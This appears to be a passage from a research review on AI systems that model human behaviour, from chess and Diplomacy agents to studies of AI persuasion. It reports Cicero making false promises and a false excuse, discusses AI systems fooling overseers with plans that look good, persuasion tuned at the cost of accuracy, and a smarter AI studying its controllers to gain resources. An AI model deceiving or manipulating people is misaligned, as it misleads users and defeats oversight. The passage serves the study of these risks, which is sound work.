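Maia-2 was trained on slower games than these, which may have lowered its score. People with the same rating often choose different moves in the same position, and nobody knows how close 57% is to the best possible score.

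The smallest Maia-3 predicts people without being generally capable. It has a tiny fraction of GPT-3.5's parameters and can only do chess, yet it predicts chess players better. Monroe and colleagues also trained a larger network of the same design on Leela's games against itself, and using that network made Leela more than 100 points stronger. The same design can therefore produce a good predictor of people or a better engine, depending on the games it is trained on.

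### Predicting strong players

Most engines choose a move by *search*, which means trying out moves, likely replies and replies to those. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that adding search to Maia lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points, which suggested that planning makes people harder to predict.

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, found the opposite with different settings. Their search explored only 50 short lines of play and stayed close to the moves that Maia already considered likely. Accuracy rose from 51.1% to 51.3% for players in the 1100 band and from 53.2% to 54.3% for those in the 1900 band. When they let the search stray too far from Maia's predictions, accuracy fell below where it had started. This is probably because better players look further ahead, so a program has to look about as far ahead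 as they do to predict them. They also note that the strongest Maia, which doesn't search, plays clearly worse than the people it imitates in all but the fastest games.

Allie's results against human opponents show that a program can become much stronger while its average accuracy barely changes. Zhang and colleagues had it play on Lichess, set to match its opponents' level. Against players rated about 2,500, it performed at 2,136 without search and at 2,528 with more search in positions where it expected a person to think for longer. Search added almost 400 rating points but raised overall move-matching accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. This can happen because a single blunder can lose a game. If one in every 40 of a program's moves is a blunder that a strong player would never make, its accuracy drops by only 2.5 percentage points, but it may lose most of its games.

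*Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) studied the very best online players. Maia-3 proposes 16 likely moves, Stockfish evaluates each one, and a small network uses both outputs to revise Maia-3's probabilities. For fast games by players rated above 3,000, this raised the accuracy of move predictions from 60.1% to 66.1%. Carlson also trained two versions that differed only in whether they received Stockfish's evaluations. The evaluations helped most when the move Maia-3 rated most likely was a tactical mistake that the player had avoided.

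Matilda hardly improved predictions for players between 2,500 and 2,800. Carlson supplied almost no Stockfish evaluations for these players, so the result doesn't show that search is useless at those levels. Cheating may also have affected the results, since an engine would be good at predicting people who secretly consult one. Carlson removed accounts that Lichess had flagged, but some cheats may have escaped notice. A similar test in the board game Go is reassuring because search improved predictions of professionals' moves in 2014 and 2015, before they had superhuman programs to learn from, though it made almost no difference for strong amateurs.

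Predicting experts therefore seems to require some of their ability to plan. A developer who wants to predict careful expert judgments may also need a system that can plan, even if snap judgments are easy to predict without planning. Matilda keeps the planning in a separate engine that can be switched off, but a network that runs no explicit search may still do some planning. Monroe and colleagues cite an earlier study that found signs of learned look-ahead inside one of Leela's networks.

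### Cooking with a partner

A chess engine doesn't need to account for how people play because an opponent's mistakes only help it. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) uses a simple example to show why cooperation is different. In a competitive game, a program plans for a perfect opponent and a score of 3, but it scores 7 when the opponent errs. In a cooperative game, it plans for a perfect partner and a score of 8, but both players score 1 when the partner errs.

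Carroll and colleagues tested this with a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks share a small kitchen and have to put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, plate it and serve it. Each soup earns the team 20 points, and a game lasts 400 time steps. The study used five kitchens, some so cramped that the cooks easily bumped into each other.

Some of the agents learned by playing with copies of themselves or within a small group of other agents. Another practised with a crude model of a human partner, a small network trained on fewer than ten recorded games per kitchen. The model got stuck so often that Carroll and colleagues added a rule to make it move at random when it did. In two of the kitchens, the model played clearly worse than people.

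The self-trained agents cooperated very well with copies of themselves. When they were paired with a second human model, trained on different recordings, they struggled to do as well as a simple imitation of a person. The agent that had practised with the first human model scored much higher, closer to an agent that had practised with the second model itself.

Sixty people then played with the agents. In three kitchens, the agent trained with the human model scored higher than both the agents trained with copies of themselves and those trained in a group. In the other two, it scored about the same as the better of those two kinds. Its overall lead was statistically significant (p = 0.01 against the first kind and below 0.01 against the second). In some kitchens, it and its human partner outscored pairs of people. But Carroll and colleagues had excluded games in which people did nothing or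 deliberately got in the way. With the obstructive games included, the lead over agents trained with copies of themselves narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06).

The self-trained agents failed because they played as if their partner were like them. In one kitchen, they used only the top pot and waited beside it while the person filled the bottom one. In another, they would only go around a ring of counters in one direction, and they kept colliding with people until the people gave way. They were also much worse than the crude human model at predicting what people would do next.

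Practising with an erratic partner may have made the agent more adaptable, regardless of whether the partner resembled a person. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely but couldn't rule it out, and later work gives the idea some support. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained an agent to work with partners that had a range of habits, all generated by self-play. In a test in the ring-shaped kitchen, 25 people scored higher with this agent than the 3.25 they averaged with an expert human partner (p = 0.045).

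An adaptable agent can still fail when people want something unexpected. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an agent that had practised with many partners, all of which tried to maximise the score. When it met a person who wanted to make only tomato soup, it kept adding onions and ruined the orders. An agent can apparently learn to stay out of people's way without any data about people, but it's harder to see how it could learn their tastes that way.

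### Diplomacy without conversation

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. They write their orders secretly and reveal them all at once. An army usually needs support from another to win a fight, so players have to cooperate with rivals they may later betray. Researchers began with a version in which players can't talk.

In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, self-play can find a strategy that does well against any opponent. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) used self-play to train an agent called DORA, which became superhuman at a two-player version of Diplomacy without any human data. In the seven-player game, however, a single DORA did no better than average against six agents trained on human games, and a single agent trained on human games lost badly to six DORAs. Each was good at the game as its own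 group played it, but that skill gave it no advantage in the other group.

Jacob and colleagues found that DORA predicted only 29.1% of people's orders. A related agent trained on human data before self-play predicted 37.8%, so self-play seems to have erased much of what that agent had learned about people.

Agents that only imitate people have the opposite weakness. In games among a mixed pool of eight agents, an equal share of the points would be 14.3%, and an imitation agent got 7.9%. It predicted human orders well but planned poorly. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) had already shown that adding search just one move deep to such an agent could make it as strong as people. Jacob and colleagues wanted to do this without losing the accurate predictions. Their planner chooses a mixture of moves $\pi$ that maximises

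$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[u] - \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \tau)$$

Here $u$ is how well a move is expected to turn out, $\tau$ is the predicted human mixture of moves, and the KL divergence measures how far the plan departs from it. If the other players' behaviour is held fixed, the best mixture is

$$\pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\, e^{u(a)/\lambda}$$

Suppose people in some position attack 20% of the time and otherwise hold back, and attacking is worth 0.1 more. With $\lambda = 1$, the planner attacks 22% of the time. With $\lambda = 0.1$ it attacks 40% of the time, and with $\lambda = 0.001$ it practically always attacks.

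In real positions, an agent with a $\lambda$ of 0.1 matched people's orders as often as pure imitation did, while scoring 1.4 times as much. Lowering $\lambda$ to 0.001 made the agent stronger but less human, and it got 32.9% of the points in the mixed pool. The same search with no tie to human play got 31.3%, and the difference could be due to chance. In that pool, planning accounted for nearly all the improvement over imitation, while the tie to human play mainly served to preserve the ability to predict people. However, the pool included no people, and most of its members were built on human data.

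*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) applied the same idea during self-play training. In a 200-game tournament with 62 people, two of the resulting agents had higher average scores than everyone who played more than two games.

### Cicero

Full Diplomacy includes private negotiation between every pair of players. In 2022, the technology company Meta introduced Cicero, which Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues describe in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022). It combines a model of people, a planner and a language model, which work in sequence:

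1. A network trained on human games predicts what each player will do, using both the board and Cicero's conversations with them.
2. The planner revises these predictions on the assumption that players pursue their own interests but still behave much as people usually do. It then picks Cicero's move, along with the move it expects from the player Cicero is talking to.
3. A language model with 2.7 billion parameters writes a message that fits those two moves. It had learned from internet text and then from the messages in about 40,000 online games.
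4. Filters discard messages that make no sense, contradict the plan or would give away too much.

If the other player replies, Cicero can update its predictions and plan again, so the conversation affects its moves. Its planned moves also affect what it writes.

Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league against 82 people, who were not told that one of the players was an AI. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents. According to Meta, it ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. The players ranged widely in skill and had only a few minutes to negotiate each turn, so the league was a weaker test than a contest against experts with days to negotiate.

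The design is encouraging for someone who wants a model of people without a planner, because the network in the first step can be used by itself to predict moves without choosing any for Cicero. But the design also shows that a developer who has a good predictor can, with little work, connect it to a planner and get a system that uses the predictions to win.

### Did Cicero deceive people?

Cicero's developers described it as largely honest, and one said that it would never intentionally backstab an ally. The developers made its language model base messages about the current turn on the move Cicero actually planned to make. They also tried to remove lies from the messages it learned from.

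Peter Park and colleagues disputed this in a 2024 survey of AI deception. In one game, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea. It then promised to support England if anyone invaded there, and told Germany that England believed the promise. In another game, Cicero went offline for ten minutes and later said it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

Part of the dispute is about definitions. Park and colleagues count a system as deceptive if it systematically causes false beliefs in order to achieve something other than the truth, whether or not it intends to deceive. A system can do this even if each message about its next move matches its plan at that moment, because it may change the plan a minute later. A player who relied on Cicero's promise would be no better off because the promise matched its plan when Cicero made it. Tying messages to planned moves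 also doesn't prevent false statements about feelings, false promises about later turns, or false claims about having a girlfriend.

However, Cicero seems to have won mainly through better tactics rather than by deceiving people. Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues ran about two dozen further games in 2024 and found that it consistently outplayed people tactically but was worse than its human opponents at deception and persuasion. Playing well and understanding people were separate here too, this time within a single system.

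### What games leave out

In these games, an AI system can be good at playing or at predicting people without being good at both. Leela and DORA play well but predict people badly, while Maia and the Diplomacy imitators predict people well but play much worse than the best engines and planners. The two skills are most clearly separate in chess, where the best move doesn't depend on what anyone is thinking. In Diplomacy, where success depends on other people's cooperation, the agents that did best among people could both predict and plan. Most of the work people want AI systems to do is more like Diplomacy in this respect.

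Like the networks trained on gambles and four-in-a-row, Maia-3 can be small because it needs no outside knowledge. The rules of chess never change and the board shows nearly everything relevant, whereas judging a malpractice case requires knowledge from outside the case.

Few kinds of human judgment have records as extensive as those of chess. Each of the original Maia networks learned from 12 million games, but nobody has collected 12 million examples of what people would approve of after a month of careful thought. Even in chess, data are scarce for the people who are hardest to predict. After removing bots and rule-breakers, Carlson had only 105 players rated above 3,000 on whom to test Matilda.

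## Does a good model of people bring the power to manipulate them?

Cicero combined a model of people with a planner, and a developer might hope to stay safe by building only the model. In 2019, Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed a different approach, urging others to look for ways to make highly capable AI safe without human models. One of their reasons was that designs for modelling people are close to designs for manipulating them. A system that can predict people's mistakes and what they overlook already has much of what it needs to fool them.

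Kumar and Garrabrant asked readers to imagine using an advanced AI system to design the transit network of a new city. Its developers first try it on made-up cities, including some very strange ones, and its plans look sensible and come with good arguments. Kumar and Garrabrant would trust these plans more if the system had no model of people, because it could then make a plan look good mainly by making it good. If the system can predict what the developers will approve, it can also make a bad plan look good, and the developers are checking the plan with the same judgment that the system has learned to predict. Similarly, an exam is a less reliable measure of what students know if they have studied only past papers instead of the subject.

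Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose half of each system's plans are good, and the developers approve 90% of the good ones. If they also approve a share $b$ of the bad ones, the chance that an approved plan is good is

$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{approved}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.5}{0.9 \times 0.5 + b \times 0.5}$$

The answer is 90% if $b$ is 10% for the system without a human model, and 53% if $b$ is 80% for the system with one.

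Knowing what people want should also help a system make better plans, though. If 90% of the second system's plans were good, an approved plan would be good 91% of the time, and the city would do about as well with either system. But the developers' check would add only one percentage point of confidence, compared with 40 for the first system, so they would be relying almost entirely on the system they were trying to check.

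Kumar and Garrabrant also worried about bugs. A bug that reverses the goal of a puzzle-solving system makes it fail to solve puzzles, but the same bug in a system meant to make people happy may direct it to make them miserable. OpenAI once had a small accident of this kind while training a version of GPT-2. A bug flipped the sign of the reward, and because the human raters were told to give sexually explicit text very low scores, the model learned to write only that. The researchers were asleep during training, so they didn't notice until it had finished.

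### Can a useful system do without human models?

The most common objection is that a system isn't much use to people if it has no information about what they want. Each yes-or-no fact about the desired behaviour can halve the number of possibilities, so ten such facts can pick out one behaviour from 1,024. A general rule like "avoid large side effects" provides only a few of these facts, while a good model of people provides many.

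An AI system may also learn to model people without anyone intending it. To design a transit system, it has to consider the people who will ride it, and even abstract puzzles contain information about the people who wrote them. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledged both difficulties. One reader went further and argued that nearly every practical concept is implicitly human, so a system that avoided modeling people could work on little except fundamental physics. Another replied that the aim is only to avoid particular hazards, such as a system concluding that its designer has a poor working memory.

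That reply suggests a narrower goal. A transit planner needs to know how far people will walk to a bus stop, but not which errors the city's engineers tend to miss. But a system trained to predict the engineers' approval will learn both, because the engineers approve some plans by mistake. Developers could test whether a system exploits such mistakes by having people state their preferences in a hurry and then judge the results with more time. This test would catch only the mistakes that people can recognise given the extra time.

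Oversight creates a further problem because it can teach a system about people. *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021) is a transcript of a conversation between Garrabrant and Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who is more optimistic about overseeing AI. If people grade only a system's answers to physics questions, their feedback may contain little information about people, but if they also grade how it reached those answers, as many safety proposals require, the system can learn how they think. Shah guessed that this might give a physics system ten times as much information about people, though he said he had made the number up. The extra grading would make almost no difference for a marketing system, which has to learn about people anyway.

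Shah had not appreciated this point before the conversation, but he still preferred to work on oversight. He thought oversight could make AI considerably safer, and that a plan with very little human modelling was unlikely to succeed. Garrabrant agreed that such a plan would probably fail, but he thought it was worth studying because few people were working on it and he was pessimistic about the alternatives.

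Garrabrant also explained what he meant by "close". He was less worried that a system that models people would spontaneously start manipulating them than that an overseer couldn't tell if it did. He thought that in 20 years researchers might be able to look inside a system and see whether it was thinking about physics or people. He had much less hope that they could distinguish a system honestly trying to help its overseer from one trying to manipulate her.

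Another reader thought the idea of closeness sounded like magical thinking. They gave the example of a police data scientist who wants to predict which crimes detectives will solve. A simple statistical model trained on old cases might do this fairly well, and nobody would worry that it was close to being a system for committing the perfect crime. The same reasoning could apply to a basic reward model.

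This is a good reply to the claim that any model of people is dangerous, but it is less reassuring about how people might use one. A burglar with a copy of the police model could give it descriptions of a hundred possible burglaries and carry out the one it rates least likely to be solved. Whether this worked would depend on how accurate the model was for unusual crimes. Poor accuracy on unusual inputs also leads to over-optimisation of reward models.

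### Turning a predictor into a persuader

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, did something similar with political opinions. In their experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models. Before and after the conversation, they rated their agreement with a statement about the issue from 0 to 100. The persuasive effect is the difference between their average final rating and that of a control group who had no such conversation.

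In one experiment, researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change the listener's mind. At every turn, a chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. Choosing replies this way made two open models about 2.3 points more persuasive on average. The smaller one, with 8 billion parameters, went from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training the models to imitate the most persuasive earlier conversations had no clear effect.

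So a rule for picking the reply with the highest score was enough to turn a predictor into a tool for persuasion, without improving the chatbot's ability to plan. This supports Kumar and Garrabrant more than the police example does. But the predictor was itself a version of GPT-4o, so the experiment is little evidence of what a small, narrow one could do. Using it also made commercial models only about 0.6 points more persuasive, possibly because their 12 replies were too similar for the choice to matter much.

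### Knowing the listener or knowing the facts

To test whether personalization makes models more persuasive, Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the person's initial rating and their reasons for it, and trained others on data that also included details such as age and party. Personalization added 0.4 points on average, and no method added more than one point. Information about the listener should help much more than that if persuasion depends on understanding them.

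Instructions about strategy made a bigger difference. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible had an effect of 8.3 points, compared with 10.6 for models told to concentrate on facts and evidence. Some strategies that depend on the listener did worse than the basic instruction. These included *moral reframing*, which presents an argument in terms of the listener's own values, and *deep canvassing*, which relies on sympathetic listening and personal stories.

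Argyle (2025) likewise found no evidence that tailoring a message, or turning it into a conversation, adds much to the effect of a single generic message. Hackenburg and colleagues, however, found that chatting with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message from it. A conversation lets a chatbot respond to the listener, but it also lets the chatbot present many more facts.

A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), tested AI systems against skilled human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time and could win £1,000. The researchers later coached 43 of them with a tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations.

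| Persuader | Change in the listener's rating, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 5 |
| Professional canvassers | 7 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7 |
| Elite debaters | 8 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 10 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | 10 |
| AI without limits | 14 |

The AI normally wrote 294 words per message with almost no delay, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. Once the AI had to write at their speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable factual claims in a conversation also predicted persuasion, explaining 89% of the variation between 13 groups of conversations. The number of accurate claims predicted it less well. Hackenburg and colleagues concluded that the AI's advantage came mostly from the volume of information.

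The number of claims doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, however. The limited AI still made about 12 claims per conversation. Coaching increased the debaters' claims by about 1.6, or 54%, which implies they still made fewer than five. Since the AI and the debaters were equally persuasive, each of the debaters' claims was apparently more persuasive on average. They may have chosen claims to suit the listener or argued better. But human persuaders who said they relied more on stories, the listener's values or open questions did no better than those who relied on facts.

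AI also raised more money than professional canvassers. Listeners could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 increased the average gift by 21 pence, while one with a professional canvasser increased it by 7 pence, although the canvassers' firm had spent years fundraising for that charity. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that language models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive of those tested and Grok was the least.

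Most of these effects don't last. Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After four and a half months, there was also no detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

These experiments suggest that little of AI systems' persuasive power comes from a detailed model of the individual listener. They don't show that a system could persuade without any model of people, because the researchers varied the information the chatbots had about each listener but not their general knowledge of people. Every chatbot had learned from an enormous amount of human writing, including arguments that people found convincing, and could probably predict which facts would impress a typical British adult.

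### A game that requires asking

In an ordinary conversation, there are many ways to persuade someone without understanding them, so success is weak evidence of understanding. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) introduces a game called MindGames that rules out most of these ways.

The persuader wants a partner to choose one of three proposals, such as three policies on AI. Each proposal affects three things, such as safety, the speed of development and public trust, so there are nine facts about the proposals' effects. The partner is a simple bot that likes some of these effects and dislikes others. At first it doesn't know four of the facts. Two of those four would win it over to the persuader's proposal, but if it learns all four it will prefer a different one. Flattery and eloquence don't affect the bot. It truthfully answers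 questions about what it knows and wants, but doesn't volunteer anything.

In the *revealed* version of the game, the persuader can see what the bot knows and wants. In the *hidden* version, the persuader has to ask. Someone who simply states $n$ facts at random, possibly with repeats, wins with probability

$$\frac{7^n - 2 \times 6^n + 5^n}{9^n}$$

There are $9^n$ equally likely sequences of facts, and $7^n$ of them contain neither of the facts that would spoil the plan. The other two terms on the top line remove the sequences that leave out a fact the bot needs to hear. The best $n$ is six, which wins 7.5% of the time.

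People won 29% of the games when the bot's knowledge and goals were hidden and 22% when they were revealed, so the extra information didn't help them. OpenAI's o1-preview won 78% of the revealed games, but its win rate in the hidden games was 11 points lower than people's and not reliably better than chance. It tended to state facts immediately without first finding out the bot's goals.

A variant of the hidden game blurs this apparent separation between using a model of someone's mind and acquiring one. When the only possible moves were to reveal a fact or to ask a question, and the instructions listed both, o1-preview won 80% of 20 games. A hint in the ordinary instructions that asking might help didn't produce the same improvement. The model could evidently find out what the bot wanted and use the answers, but under the ordinary instructions it usually didn't ask. Developers shouldn't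 rely on this failure to ask as a safeguard, since a small change to the task removed it.

In a follow-up, *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's later model o3 and replaced the bot with people. Some played a role with assigned preferences, and others acted on their own preferences.

| Whom they had to persuade | People, hidden | o3, hidden | People, revealed | o3, revealed |
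|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bot | 29% | 6% | 22% | 65% |
| People with assigned preferences | 34% | 51% | 35% | 66% |
| People with their own preferences | 37% | 43% | 54% | 94% |

o3 was hopeless at the hidden game against the bot but persuaded real people at least as well as human persuaders did. It asked them almost nothing, less than one question per hidden game on average. With the same messages, it would have won over the bot in only 2% of the hidden games against people with assigned preferences.

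Given what they had been told, those people almost never made a worse choice than the bot would have, and in 19% of games they made a better one, so they weren't simply gullible. Some proposals were good for both players, and people sometimes volunteered information that o3 hadn't asked for. In the last experiment, o3 could also try to change what people cared about. It told one person, for example, that tight safety controls often hide problems.

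Moore and colleagues conclude that an agent can be good at persuading people without being good at planning with a model of their minds, and vice versa. The results fit this, since people did better than o3 at the hidden game against the bot, while o3 was better at persuading people in the revealed games. But o3's lead over human persuaders in the hidden games wasn't statistically significant, and its 94% comes from just 18 games. The researchers also excluded about half of the games in the last experiment because the person's first choice didn't match the preferences they had given in a survey. Newer models may also be better at asking questions, since o3 dates from April 2025.

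The separation between modeling people and persuading them counts against Kumar and Garrabrant's argument in one respect. If persuasion doesn't require a good model of the listener, a developer can't prevent it by keeping that model crude. Limiting a chatbot to 50 words would apparently reduce persuasion more.

### Can people tell when it is happening?

Persuasion isn't always manipulation, and someone who changes their mind because of accurate information may be better off. But in the 2025 experiments, the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Listeners in the 2026 study didn't seem to notice inaccuracy. The share of false claims in a conversation correlated only 0.05 with the listener's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. The feeling of having learned a lot was as closely associated with false claims as with true ones.

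This gives some support to Garrabrant's version of closeness, because the people being informed or misled couldn't tell which was happening. The support is limited because they had about 14 minutes and couldn't look inside the model. A professional auditor could at least check the facts.

People resist more when they know what a chatbot is trying to do. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment in which some participants first saw a card saying that the chatbot was meant to persuade them and showing its exact instructions. Persuasion fell on all 60 British policy issues tested, by an estimated two points or more on each. The researchers had picked issues on which AI had previously been very persuasive. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, labelling a message as AI-generated has not been found to make it less persuasive, so people seem to be helped by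 learning the chatbot's intention rather than by learning that an AI wrote the message.

A company can write such a card only if it knows the intention. If a model has learned to win approval by misleading people, as a by-product of training on their ratings, that behavior won't appear in its instructions.

### Capable systems that know little about people

Some systems are trained without data about people. Garrabrant's example was a Go program that learns by playing against itself, and Shah's was AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. The chess engine Leela is another example.

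DORA, the self-trained Diplomacy agent, does too. It hadn't learned how people play, which did no harm in the two-player game but was a handicap in the seven-player game, where people's habits mattered.

All of these systems are narrow. Keeping information about people out of a general-purpose language model would be much harder, because people wrote nearly all of its training text, and wrote it for other people. A developer could remove novels, advice columns and psychology papers, but a physics textbook also contains information about people, such as which steps confuse students. Kumar and Garrabrant suggested training in computer-generated virtual worlds instead. Shah doubted that this would be practical for general reasoning, because a system would have to discover by something like evolution what it could learn much more easily from people.

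A direct test would compare two language models of the same size, one trained on ordinary text and the other on text stripped of as much as possible about people's beliefs, motives and opinions. If the second were nearly as good at physics and programming but much worse at predicting and persuading people, Kumar and Garrabrant's proposal would look far more practical. If the second also lacked general abilities, or still learned a good model of people from the remaining text, the proposal would look hopeless for language models.

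Even a successful result might not hold for much more capable systems. Shah thought a system that knew only science would be the safer choice if it was somewhat smarter than people, because it couldn't deceive them without understanding them. He was much more afraid of a vastly smarter one. If it had goals of its own and sought more resources, it would have a reason to study the people who controlled those resources, and it might learn what it needed very quickly.
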